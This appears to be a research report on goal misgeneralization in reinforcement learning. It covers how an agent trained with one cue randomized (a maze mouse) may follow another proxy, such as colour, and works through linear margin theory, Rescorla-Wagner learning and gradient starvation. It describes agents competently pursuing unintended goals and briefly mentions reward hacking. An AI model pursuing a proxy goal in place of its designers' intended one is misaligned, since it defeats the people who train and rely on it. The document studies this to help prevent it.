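# Proxy substitution: what an agent follows when training randomizes one misleading cue

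## Proxy goals and what it means to randomize a cue

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. It can end up following a feature that merely accompanied the goal during training, such as the spot where the goal always lay. To prevent this, designers often randomize the feature, varying it from one training episode to the next so that it no longer predicts reward. In proxy substitution, the program then follows another feature that still predicts reward, such as the colour of the goal object, instead of the goal the designer intended.

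### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

Researchers call the learning program an agent. Its policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available move, given what the agent observes. The environment returns a number called the reward after each move, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose input is often just the pixels of a game screen.

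Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered a maze game in which a mouse searches for cheese. An algorithm generates a new maze for each level, so the mouse cannot rely on one memorized sequence of turns. The cheese can be anywhere in the original game, but in the altered version it is in the top-right corner of every training level.

Suppose the cheese is also always a yellow wedge, and the maze holds nothing else that is yellow or wedge-shaped. Position, colour and shape then predict the reward equally well. A mouse that heads for the corner, one that heads for anything yellow and one that heads for anything wedge-shaped all take the same path and collect the same reward.

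A cue is any feature of the environment or the observation that predicts reward in training. This mouse has three: the cheese's shape, its color and its location in the corner. The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, both in the training mazes and in new ones. Suppose the designer wants the mouse to find cheese of any color. Shape is then the core feature, the one that defines the intended goal. "Go to the corner" and "go to the yellow thing" are proxies, which coincide with the intended goal in training but can differ from it later.

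The literature on reward hacking uses the word "proxy" differently. There, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes it, the proxy is a flawed reward that the agent optimizes in place of the true one. In this report, a proxy is something the mouse may learn to follow even though its reward is correct.

### Competent, correctly rewarded and still wrong

When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese after training, the mouse kept going to the corner where the cheese had been. They call this goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were optimizing a different reward function from the one it was trained on.

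A low score alone does not establish this, since a mouse that keeps bumping into walls also misses the cheese. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the difference with a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as before but followed the new partner and was penalized repeatedly. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not contain an internal representation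 of a goal.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to define "goal-directed" precisely. They compare two explanations of a path through a maze, an agent optimizing some reward and a "device" executing a fixed policy. If the agent explanation makes the observed path more probable on average, and test reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a small gridworld, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when its starting point moved. The definition is weaker on test reward because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out, Langosco and colleagues never say formally what counts as low.

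Better general skills fix failures caused by incompetence, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that they may not help when the goal has misgeneralized, and may even make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward. When the reward is wrongly specified, the designer writes down the wrong objective, and the agent scores well by doing something unwanted. A goal-misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent learned to run to the end of the level, although it received reward if and only if it collected the coin. The goal had therefore been specified correctly.

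### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Whether training can correct a corner-seeking mouse depends on the levels that the mouse meets. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave this idea an exact form. Take a level θ (one particular maze, with its walls, starting point and cheese), an intended goal R and a proxy goal R̃, both written as reward functions. Let Best(R, θ) stand for the set of policies with the highest expected return in θ when R supplies the reward, where the return is the total reward with later reward counting for less. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

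Best(R̃, θ) ⊆ Best(R, θ),

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. The level is *distinguishing* if the inclusion fails, so that at least one policy does as well as possible by the proxy and less than optimally by the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for a margin C as well: a level is C-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best achievable return under R. With C = 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing.

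The two goals have unequal roles by design. Levels are classified by whether they ever penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy at the expense of the intended goal. Non-distinguishing levels never do, while distinguishing levels penalize at least some such policies. The full name is "possibly proxy-distinguishing" because the penalized policies may not include the one being trained.

In the mouse example, when the cheese is in the corner, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing for "corner" and "cheese". (Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese in the top left, but the same reasoning applies.) When the cheese is in the middle of the maze, a mouse can walk to the corner and stay there until time runs out, which is optimal for "corner" but earns nothing for "cheese", so the level is distinguishing. A few mazes with moved cheese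 are still non-distinguishing, such as those where walls seal off the cheese and every policy earns zero for "cheese".

The definition always concerns a pair of goals, so randomizing one cue can separate the intended goal from one proxy but not from another. Suppose the proxy is "go to the yellow thing" in the same maze with the cheese in the middle, and the cheese is the only yellow thing there. Both goals are rewarded at the same times, so every policy earns the same return under both, and the same policies are optimal for both. The level is non-distinguishing for "yellow" and "cheese" wherever the designer moves the cheese.

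| Level (everything reachable) | Distinguishes "corner" from "cheese"? | Distinguishes "yellow thing" from "cheese"? |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese in the corner | No | No |
| Yellow cheese elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Blue cheese in the corner, yellow gem elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Blue cheese and yellow gem, both away from the corner | Yes | Yes |

Randomizing the position adds levels of the kind in the second row. No quantity of them produces a training signal against following yellow.

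To randomize a cue is to vary it independently of the goal during training. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) defines the ideal case for a simplified model of classification, where an edit randomizes a cue if it replaces the cue's value with an independent fair coin flip and changes nothing else. Cues that training randomizes are *covered*, and cues that it leaves correlated with reward are *uncovered*. Moving the cheese only within the top-right quarter of the maze does not make position independent of the goal, because position still helps predict where the cheese is.

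Domain randomization, the standard way to train in complex environments, samples levels from a fixed distribution, so it randomizes only the features that the level generator varies. A cue can therefore keep predicting the reward even when the levels vary. In the original experiment, every maze had different walls, but the corner predicted the reward in all of them.

Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. After the designer randomizes the position, colour still meets the second condition. The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, even together, so they don't imply that the mouse will follow yellow. It might learn to look for cheese instead. Experiments are needed to find out which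 happens, and under what circumstances.

### Learned, exposed or increased

Suppose a mouse trained with randomized positions enters a maze with a blue wedge of cheese and a yellow gem, and goes to the gem. This does not show that randomizing the position made the mouse rely on colour, because the mouse may have relied on colour all along.

Experimenters use two main tests. A *flip test* makes one or more cues point away from the correct answer and leaves the rest unchanged. A *choice test* offers two objects that each share a different feature with the training goal, and records which one the agent reaches first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran choice tests on 1,000 unseen mazes per agent and also recorded episode length to check competence. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent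 moving at random took about 96. They also put an invisible object in the maze. Agents heading for the visible goal stepped on it by accident about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% already indicates full preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects and separately counted those in which the agent reached neither, which distinguishes indifference between the objects from failure to reach either one.

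With such tests in hand, one can separate three outcomes.

The claim that *the agent has learned the intended goal* is about the agent after randomization, so tests run after randomization can support it. The mouse should competently find the cheese when position and colour would both lead it elsewhere. Such tests support the claim only for the cues they include. A mouse that prefers blue cheese to a yellow gem may still be following size if the cheese was always the larger object. Showing that randomization caused the success also requires a comparison agent trained without it.

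*The test has exposed a second proxy.* On this reading, the mouse already relied partly on colour while the cheese lay in the corner, but its stronger attachment to the corner hid this. Supporting the claim requires measuring colour reliance before randomization, and an ordinary choice test may not do that. A mouse that heads straight for the corner will pass both the gem and the cheese, showing no preference even if colour has some influence on it. The experimenter has to control for position, for example by placing the two objects equally far from the mouse and equally far from the corner, or by blocking off the corner. A blocked corner is new to the mouse, so a null result there is weak evidence.

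The claim that *reliance on the second proxy has increased* is the strongest of the three and needs the most evidence. The same test, with position removed as a cue, has to show that colour influences the agent's choices more after randomization than before. The baseline can be the same agent at an earlier stage or a separate agent trained with the cheese in a fixed position. If it is the same agent, longer training may explain the change. A difference between separate agents may be due to chance, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents differing only in the random seed of their training run could prefer different objects. That comparison therefore has to be between groups of agents, not two individuals.

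There is some reason to expect an increase. Brown and Young found that when an agent already values one feature of a goal object, it comes to value the object's other features less than it otherwise would. By the same mechanism, a mouse that has learned to rely on the corner might learn little about colour, and learn more once the corner no longer predicts reward. This extrapolates from features of objects to positions, and only a before-and-after measurement would confirm it.

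Rising error rates do not by themselves show that an agent has put more weight on a misleading cue. Suppose each cue adds its weight to the score for the correct choice when it points the right way and subtracts it when it points the wrong way, with weights of 3 for position, 2 for colour and 1 for shape. In a test where only colour points the wrong way, the score is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the agent chooses correctly. Without the weight on position, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent makes an error. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support, because position had been helping to offset colour's misleading effect. Colour's share of the total weight also doubles, from a third to two thirds, but its own weight stays at 2. Reports of a "Whac-a-Mole" effect in image classifiers, in which suppressing one shortcut is said to amplify another, could have the same explanation where they rely on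 error rates alone.

### Why colour counts as a proxy

So far we have assumed a designer who wants cheese of any colour, but the training data do not contain that fact. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy problem in which a network has to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the two classes can be separated by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by the location of the object. Test pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network uses, so finding out requires pictures that vary one of the features. They write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

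The mouse's reward function only partly settles the matter. Its code refers to the cheese and not to yellow, so it determines how much reward a blue cheese would have earned in training. But training included no blue cheese, so nothing in the agent's experience reflects that. Some tests also use objects that the reward code doesn't cover. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, neither of which had earned reward in training. The agent usually went for the gem. They call this goal misgeneralization only on the condition that the agent "is meant to collect lines", and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attach the same condition when they repeat the experiment.

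The corner is an easier case, because few people would put cheese in a maze and want the mouse to ignore it. Intuition helps less with colour and shape, and an experimenter who has not said beforehand which feature defines the goal can call almost any preference a failure. If the designer had wanted yellow things, a mouse that walks past blue cheese to a yellow gem would count as a success for randomization. The designer's goal doesn't change how much colour sways the mouse, or whether colour swayed it less before.

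## Theory: what a linear model predicts when some cues are randomized

*Peel, Don't Whack*, a preprint by Alavi, uses a simple model to show how randomizing one cue can improve the worst case and still cause new errors. Alavi discloses that generative AI helped develop the model, draft the proofs and design the experiments, and that a separate AI review checked the proofs. The main results take only a few lines of algebra, so readers can check them directly.

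### One core feature and several shortcuts

The learner in this model is a classifier that assigns each input one of two equally common labels. Suppose the mouse stands at a fork and has to choose the branch that leads to the cheese, left or right. The shape cue points to the branch where the mouse sees a wedge, the colour cue to the branch where it sees something yellow, and the position cue to the branch that leads towards the corner. Shape is the core feature, but it sometimes points the wrong way because the mouse sees shapes poorly from a distance.

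A cue's reliability is the share of training inputs in which it points to the correct label. Its size is the magnitude of the signal it adds to the input. The cues are wrong independently, given the correct label. The classifier multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label by the sign of the sum.

Alavi makes precise the earlier point that only the designer's intention sets the core feature apart. If we swap the names of a core feature and a shortcut but leave the training data unchanged, the correct label flips wherever the two cues disagree. A classifier's accuracies on these inputs under the two namings therefore add up to 100%, so no training method can do well under both.

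### Salience and the margin rule

When the cues are noisy, the salience of a cue with reliability ρ is the log-odds

s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

A cue that is right half the time has salience 0. One that is right nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1 and salience 2.20.

A flip group is a set of test inputs in which the core points the right way, a chosen set of shortcuts points the wrong way, and the remaining shortcuts point the right way. Its margin is

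M = (core salience) + (saliences of uncovered cues that point the right way) − (saliences of uncovered cues that point the wrong way).

The classifier is right on the whole group if M is positive and wrong on the whole group otherwise. The sum excludes covered cues. Alavi proves this rule for two training regimes.

In the logistic regime, the cues are noisy and the training data unlimited. Logistic regression fits the weighted sum to the log-odds of the label given the input. If colour is right nine times in ten, seeing yellow on the left multiplies the odds that the cheese is on the left by 9. A position cue that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 19. Because the cues err independently, these factors multiply and their logarithms add, so the best weights make each cue contribute its own log-odds. After the designer randomizes position, it is right half the time, so it multiplies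 the odds by 1 and contributes nothing. Colour is still right nine times in ten, so it still contributes ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The size of a cue's signal doesn't affect its contribution, because a larger weight makes up for a weaker signal.

In the max-margin regime, the data are noiseless, so the core and every uncovered shortcut are right in every training example. Many sets of weights then classify the training data perfectly. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, approaches one of them, the max-margin classifier. For a given overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), this classifier makes the lowest score of a correct label in the training data as high as possible, which it does by spreading weight across cues. If shape and colour both have size 1, a weight of 1 on shape alone gives a score of 1, while weights of 0.71 on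 each have the same overall size and give a score of 1.41. In this regime, a cue's salience is its squared size, and the margin rule is otherwise the same.

A maze where only the cheese's position varies is closer to this second regime if the mouse sees well, because every piece of cheese is both wedge-shaped and yellow. The classifier can therefore still use colour even when the core feature is perfectly reliable.

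A linear model can also rely on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a perfect core feature, a shortcut ten times as large that was right about 90% of the time, and 298 dimensions of random noise. The classifier got every training example right but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorized the exceptions from their noise. The training method is partly responsible. Puli and colleagues prove that, when data of this kind has fewer dimensions than examples, a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example uses only the core feature.

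### The worst case improves while one group fails

We calculated the following numbers ourselves for the logistic regime, assuming that shape, the core, is right 80% of the time (salience 1.39), colour 90% (2.20) and position 95% (2.94). The table gives the margin of each flip group. A negative margin means the classifier gets the whole group wrong.

| Test group | Nothing randomized | Position randomized | Colour randomized | Both randomized |
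|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue flipped | +6.53 | +3.58 | +4.33 | +1.39 |
| Colour flipped | +2.13 | −0.81 | +4.33 | +1.39 |
| Position flipped | +0.64 | +3.58 | −1.56 | +1.39 |
| Both flipped | −3.76 | −0.81 | −1.56 | +1.39 |

With nothing randomized, the colour-flipped group has a margin of 1.39 + 2.94 − 2.20 = +2.13. Randomizing position removes the 2.94 and leaves −0.81, so the classifier goes from always getting this group right to always getting it wrong. The same change raises the lowest margin in the column from −3.76 to −0.81. Randomizing both cues gives every group a margin of +1.39.

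Both effects follow from the margin rule. In the worst group, every uncovered cue points the wrong way, so the margin is the core salience minus the saliences of all the uncovered cues. Covering another cue removes its salience from the subtraction, which raises the margin, so the worst group's accuracy can't fall. It can stay at zero, though, as it does here when the designer randomizes position alone. A designer who then tests the classifier only on flipped colours sees accuracy drop from 100% to 0% and no sign of improvement.

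When the newly covered cue pointed the right way for a group, covering it lowers the group's margin by that cue's salience. The group goes from correct to wrong exactly when its old margin was above zero and no larger than that salience. The colour-flipped group had a margin of 2.13 and loses 2.94, so it fails.

This is the loss of accidental support described earlier, and in the logistic regime it is the whole explanation. Colour contributes 2.20 to the margin both before and after position is randomized. With position held neutral at test, the colour-flipped group's margin is 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81 in both cases. Randomizing position therefore exposed the model's reliance on colour without increasing it.

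The classifier's choices still change a lot. With nothing randomized, any two cues outweigh the third, so the classifier follows the majority. Colour decides the outcome only when shape and position disagree, which happens in 23% of ordinary training inputs. After the designer randomizes position, colour outweighs shape and decides every case. An observer who records only choices would see the mouse switch from following a mixture of cues to following yellow. Flipping the colour would change the choice much more often, which would suggest a large increase in reliance on colour, even though the flip would move the score no further than before.

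Randomizing cues also lowers accuracy on inputs drawn from the original training distribution. The classifier is right on 96.7% of these inputs with nothing randomized, 90% with position randomized and 80% with both cues randomized. Accuracy falls because randomization takes away cues that helped in training, so it is worth doing only if those cues may fail later.

In the max-margin regime, whether reliance on the remaining shortcuts increases depends on how reliance is measured. Alavi gives an example with a core of size 1 and three shortcuts of sizes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With the overall size of the weights fixed at 1, covering the largest shortcut raises the weight on the second from 0.467 to 0.548. But the weight on the core rises by the same factor, so the second shortcut is no stronger relative to the core. The model still goes from classifying the group with the two smaller shortcuts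 flipped correctly (1 + 0.81 against 1.13) to misclassifying it (1 against 1.13).

To check the algebra, Alavi fitted logistic regressions to 100,000 simulated examples at a time. The margin rule gave the wrong answer for 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, all of them near ties. In another set of simulations, 98.4% of the 813 predicted switches from correct to wrong occurred. The simulated data satisfy the model's assumptions by construction, so Alavi's experiments on image networks are a harder test of the theory.

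### When partial coverage is enough

Randomizing only some of the shortcuts is sometimes enough. The classifier gets every flip group right if and only if the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the cues that are not randomized. In the example above, shape is weaker than either shortcut, so both must be randomized. If the mouse saw better and shape were right 92% of the time, shape's salience would be 2.44. Randomizing position would then be enough, since 2.44 exceeds colour's 2.20, but randomizing only colour would not, since position's salience is 2.94. Randomizing cues in decreasing order of salience, until the rest add up to less than the core, always gives the smallest sufficient set.

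Two uncovered cues can together outweigh the core even when neither can alone. In Alavi's max-margin example, the core has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have 0.8 each. Flipping one shortcut gives a margin of 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1, but flipping both gives 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. A designer who tests by flipping one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores both.

Partial coverage that barely suffices can also fail easily if some of the edits meant to randomize position accidentally reverse the core as well, without changing the label. For the logistic regime, Alavi derives the share of such faulty edits that the classifier can tolerate. With shape at 92% and colour uncovered, we calculate that share to be only 2.4%, compared with 50% if the designer also randomizes colour. The tolerance can be even lower with noiseless data. In one simulation, a single faulty edit among 1,000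 examples reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, although regularization, a penalty on large weights, restored some tolerance.

### Randomizing only some of the training inputs

So far, every training input has had its covered cues randomized. Designers often mix randomized and original inputs instead, and in the logistic regime a covered cue then keeps some of its weight. If the designer randomizes a share q of the inputs, a cue with original reliability ρ has an effective reliability of

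(1 − q)ρ + q/2.

With q at one half, position is right 72.5% of the time, and its salience falls from 2.94 to 0.97. The colour-flipped group then has a margin of 1.39 + 0.97 − 2.20 = +0.16, so the classifier still gets it right. It fails on this group only when q passes about 57%. The worst group's margin improves steadily as q rises, from −3.76 with no randomization to −1.78 at one half and −0.81 when randomization is complete. A classifier could therefore pass a test on flipped colours when q is one half and fail it when randomization is complete, even though complete randomization gives the better worst-case margin.

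The formula is exact when the designer randomizes one cue. If several cues are randomized in the same inputs, they are no longer independent in the mixture, so the formula becomes an approximation. Alavi found that only about 35% of the predicted switches from correct to wrong occurred in simulations with half the inputs edited.

In the max-margin regime, one training input in which position points the wrong way is enough in principle to remove the weight on position, however small a share of the training set it is. Any weight on position that raises the scores of the other inputs lowers the score of that one, and the max-margin solution maximizes the lowest score. By the same reasoning, one input with a misleading colour would remove the weight on colour. This may not hold in practice, because gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and because a classifier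 with enough irrelevant detail to draw on can memorize the exceptions, as happened in the experiment by Puli and colleagues.

### Deleting a feature from a regression

In an older result, the weight on the remaining cue does increase. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied regression, where the learner predicts a number. They deleted a misleading feature from the input instead of randomizing it. Their learner has fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and it picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

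In their example, the training set is a single point with a target of 2. One core feature and two spurious features equal 1, and two other core features equal 0. The three active weights must add up to 2, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 2/3. Deleting one spurious feature raises the other two active weights to 1 each. Changing the remaining spurious feature by one unit then moves the prediction by 1 instead of 2/3.

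For spurious feature i, the general formula is

wᵢ = (tᵢ − Σ wⱼcᵢⱼ) / (1 + cᵢᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other spurious features j. Here tᵢ measures how far feature i overlaps with the target in the training data, and cᵢⱼ how far features i and j overlap with each other. In the example, tᵢ is 2 and every c is 1. Deleting the second of two spurious features removes the subtracted term, so the first gains weight if the two overlap positively and the second had a positive weight. Without any overlap, nothing changes. The logistic model behaves differently because it has unlimited data and gives each cue the weight that its own reliability warrants, which leaves no shortfall for the others to make up.

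The deletion improves predictions for some test inputs and worsens them for others. The two further core features each have a true effect of 2, but training contains no direct information about them. Because the spurious features also depend on them, the learner implicitly gives each an effect of −2. The deletion changes these effects to −3 and 0, so predictions get worse for inputs that vary mainly in the first feature and better for inputs that vary mainly in the second.

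Khani and Liang found similarly uneven effects in a small neural network trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person is wearing lipstick. Deleting the information about earrings raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing earrings without lipstick, but lowered it from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both. Overall accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.5%.

They also compared a network that received both hair colour and earrings as extra features with one that received only earrings. Without hair colour, the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the worst setting of the earrings feature widened from 15.4 to 16.8 percentage points. This agrees with their theory, but the difference is small, and the gap could also have widened because the network no longer had hair colour to help it, even if it put no more weight on earrings.

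In the regression model, a balanced cue can also still get nonzero weight. In another example from Khani and Liang, a spurious feature equals 1 in both of two training examples, whose targets are 1 and 0. The feature cannot separate them, yet the smallest-norm weights that fit the data give it a weight of 1/3. Alavi gets weights of exactly zero by assuming unlimited data or, in the max-margin regime, randomized examples whose cue patterns cancel out. A few mazes with moved cheese may not meet either condition.

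### What the linear model leaves out

Alavi's classifier receives each cue as a separate number, while an agent that sees pixels has to learn to detect yellow things, wedges and corners. Linear theory also treats reliability and ease of detection separately, since only reliability matters in the logistic regime and only size in the max-margin regime. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied both together and compared each trained model's use of a shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. Linear models came close to the optimum, but models with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and greater depth increased this excess. In images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network favoured the larger object even when its colour was the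 less reliable guide.

Reliability alone therefore does not determine how much a network relies on colour. *Peel, Don't Whack* includes no mechanism by which learning about position could hold back learning about colour, so it cannot predict how much more a network would learn about colour once position stopped predicting reward. Reliability also interacts with availability, meaning how readily a network picks up a cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the correct label. The same measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one, so a second cue may go undetected until the first is removed.

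The classifier also gets a correct label for every input, whatever it chooses, but a mouse learns about reward only from the places it visits. If the mouse always finds yellow cheese first, it may never try the branch where it would learn that colour is misleading. A designer who counts the levels with a misleading colour would then overestimate how much evidence against colour the mouse has seen.

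Which cues predict reward depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the level generator. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes *policy confounding*, in which an agent picks up spurious correlations because it keeps following certain trajectories. For example, a mouse might always search a large open room by running clockwise along the outer wall. The cheese then always comes into view on its right, even if the designer randomized the cheese's position within the room. "Cheese is on the right" is a reliable cue for this mouse, but it fails if the mouse has to run the other way. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from the usual kind of distribution shift, because the environment stays the same and only the agent's path through it changes. Alavi's model treats a cue's reliability as a fixed property of the training data, so a covered cue stays covered, but in reinforcement learning the agent's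 behaviour can make that cue predictive again.

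## Theory: how cues compete during learning

In Alavi's logistic model, colour gets the same weight whether or not position predicts reward. That model describes a classifier that has finished learning from unlimited data. A network learns in steps from its own errors, and a cue that it learns quickly can remove most of those errors before the network learns much about slower cues. If position is the fast cue and the designer randomizes it, the errors return and the network can come to rely more on a slower cue such as colour.

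### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Psychologists first studied this kind of competition in animals. In Leon Kamin's design, an animal first learns that one stimulus, such as a light, predicts an outcome. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light and keeps the outcome the same. The animal learns little about the tone, an effect called *blocking*. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* points out that this happens even when the tone accompanies the outcome as often as in experiments where animals do learn about it. In *overshadowing*, both stimuli are present from the start, and the animal learns less about the weaker one than if that stimulus had appeared alone.

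Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule that accounts for both effects. As *How common is a common error term?* writes it, the strength V of a cue changes on each trial by

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV).

Here λ is the total strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The difference between them is the prediction error. The learning rate β depends on the outcome, and α is the cue's salience, which in this rule means how fast the cue gains strength.

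Suppose position has a salience of 0.5 and colour 0.1, β and λ are both 1, and both strengths start at zero. When the mouse finds its first piece of cheese, position gains 0.5 and colour 0.1, which leaves an error of 0.4. The second piece adds 0.2 and 0.04, and the error falls to 0.16. Position always gains five times as much as colour, so the strengths settle at 0.83 and 0.17, where the error is zero. Colour would have reached 1 if it had been the only cue, so position has overshadowed it.

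If the designer randomizes position, the position cue appears as often without cheese as with it, while yellow still appears only with cheese. When the mouse sees the position cue alone and finds nothing, the error is negative and position loses strength. The remaining cues then predict the cheese less well, so colour gains strength the next time the mouse finds cheese. Position ends at 0 and colour at 1, six times its earlier strength.

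This depends on all the cues sharing one error. Rescorla and Wagner replaced the earlier theory's separate error for each cue with a single error based on the sum of the cues' predictions. With separate errors, colour would have reached 1 alongside position, and randomizing position would not have affected colour. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment that supports the shared error. Rescorla paired two stimuli with reward, first separately and then together, and the animals' responses to each stimulus became weaker. Together, the stimuli predicted more reward than the animals received, so the error was negative even though the animals were still being rewarded.

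Pearce and Hall (1980) contrast two kinds of theory about these effects. In one, a well-predicted outcome stops causing learning. In the other, the added cue becomes ineffective, so it might stay hard to learn about for a while after the first cue is gone. Ralph Miller proposed instead that the animal learns about both cues, and that they compete when it is tested. Removing the first cue would then reveal what the animal had already learned about the second.

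### Adding the core feature

The cheese's shape also predicts reward, so it still competes with colour when position is randomized. A model with only position and colour omits this competition. The table gives each cue's final strength if shape, the core feature, has half the salience of colour.

| Cue | Salience | Nothing randomized | Position randomized | Position and colour randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
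| Position | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Shape (core) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1 |

Colour and shape always appear together, so the same error updates the strength of both. Colour is twice as salient, so it gains twice as much at every step. Randomizing position makes both cues 4.3 times as strong and leaves their ratio at two to one. The learning rule does not favour the intended goal, so shape would gain more than colour only if it started out more salient.

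The order of training also matters. If the mouse had first learned that yellow things of any shape bring reward, colour would already have a strength of 1, so later training on yellow wedges would leave no error from which to learn about shape. This effect is called blocking. Similarly, Brown and Young's maze agents learned less about an object's other features when they already valued one of them.

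Salience determines the outcome only while colour and shape always appear together. If the mouse also found blue cheese, and yellow gems that earned nothing, the errors on those trials would eventually drive colour to 0 and shape to 1, regardless of their salience.

### Gradient starvation

Something similar happens in neural networks. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. Each example then adjusts the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. With two labels, that probability is 0.5 for an example the network is undecided about and 0.01 for one it gets right with 99% confidence. If position alone brings the network to 99%, the signal for learning about colour and shape falls to a fiftieth of what it was.

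*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) developed a more general theory and illustrated it with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated the classes by a narrow gap. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, several standard forms of regularization and a different optimizer did not change this. Randomizing a cue is like undoing the shift, because the first coordinate no longer suffices and the network has to use the other.

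In their theory, every feature has a strength s, and z* is the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the response to feature 2:

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of two slightly coupled features, in a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights. Conversely, weakening position slightly should increase the response to colour. The theorem doesn't give the size of this increase, and its features are mathematical directions that need not match anything a person would call colour or position. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) adds that the proof does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. But it gives a similar account of texture images, in which networks learned from coarse patterns first and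 could learn from fine detail when no coarse patterns competed with it.

Pezeshki and colleagues also used red and green images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low digits (0 to 4) and high ones (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test. A standard network scored 23.7% on the test images, while one trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0%.

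This comparison is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. Colour was the more reliable cue in training, so by the margin rule even a classifier with statistically ideal weights would follow colour whenever the two cues conflicted, and would score about 10% on the test. The standard network could therefore have learned the digit cue well and still scored low because it gave colour more weight.

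Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This stops the network from becoming very confident, so it keeps learning from the examples. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, although they chose the settings using the test images. The network still followed colour when colour was the only cue, but with less confidence, and the digit could override it.

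In reinforcement learning, the comparable signal is often the difference between the reward the agent receives and the reward it expected. A mouse that reliably finds cheese by running to the corner gets little of this signal. Cues may compete in the same way here, but this is less certain than for classifiers because the agent's behaviour also determines which examples it sees.

### Simplicity bias

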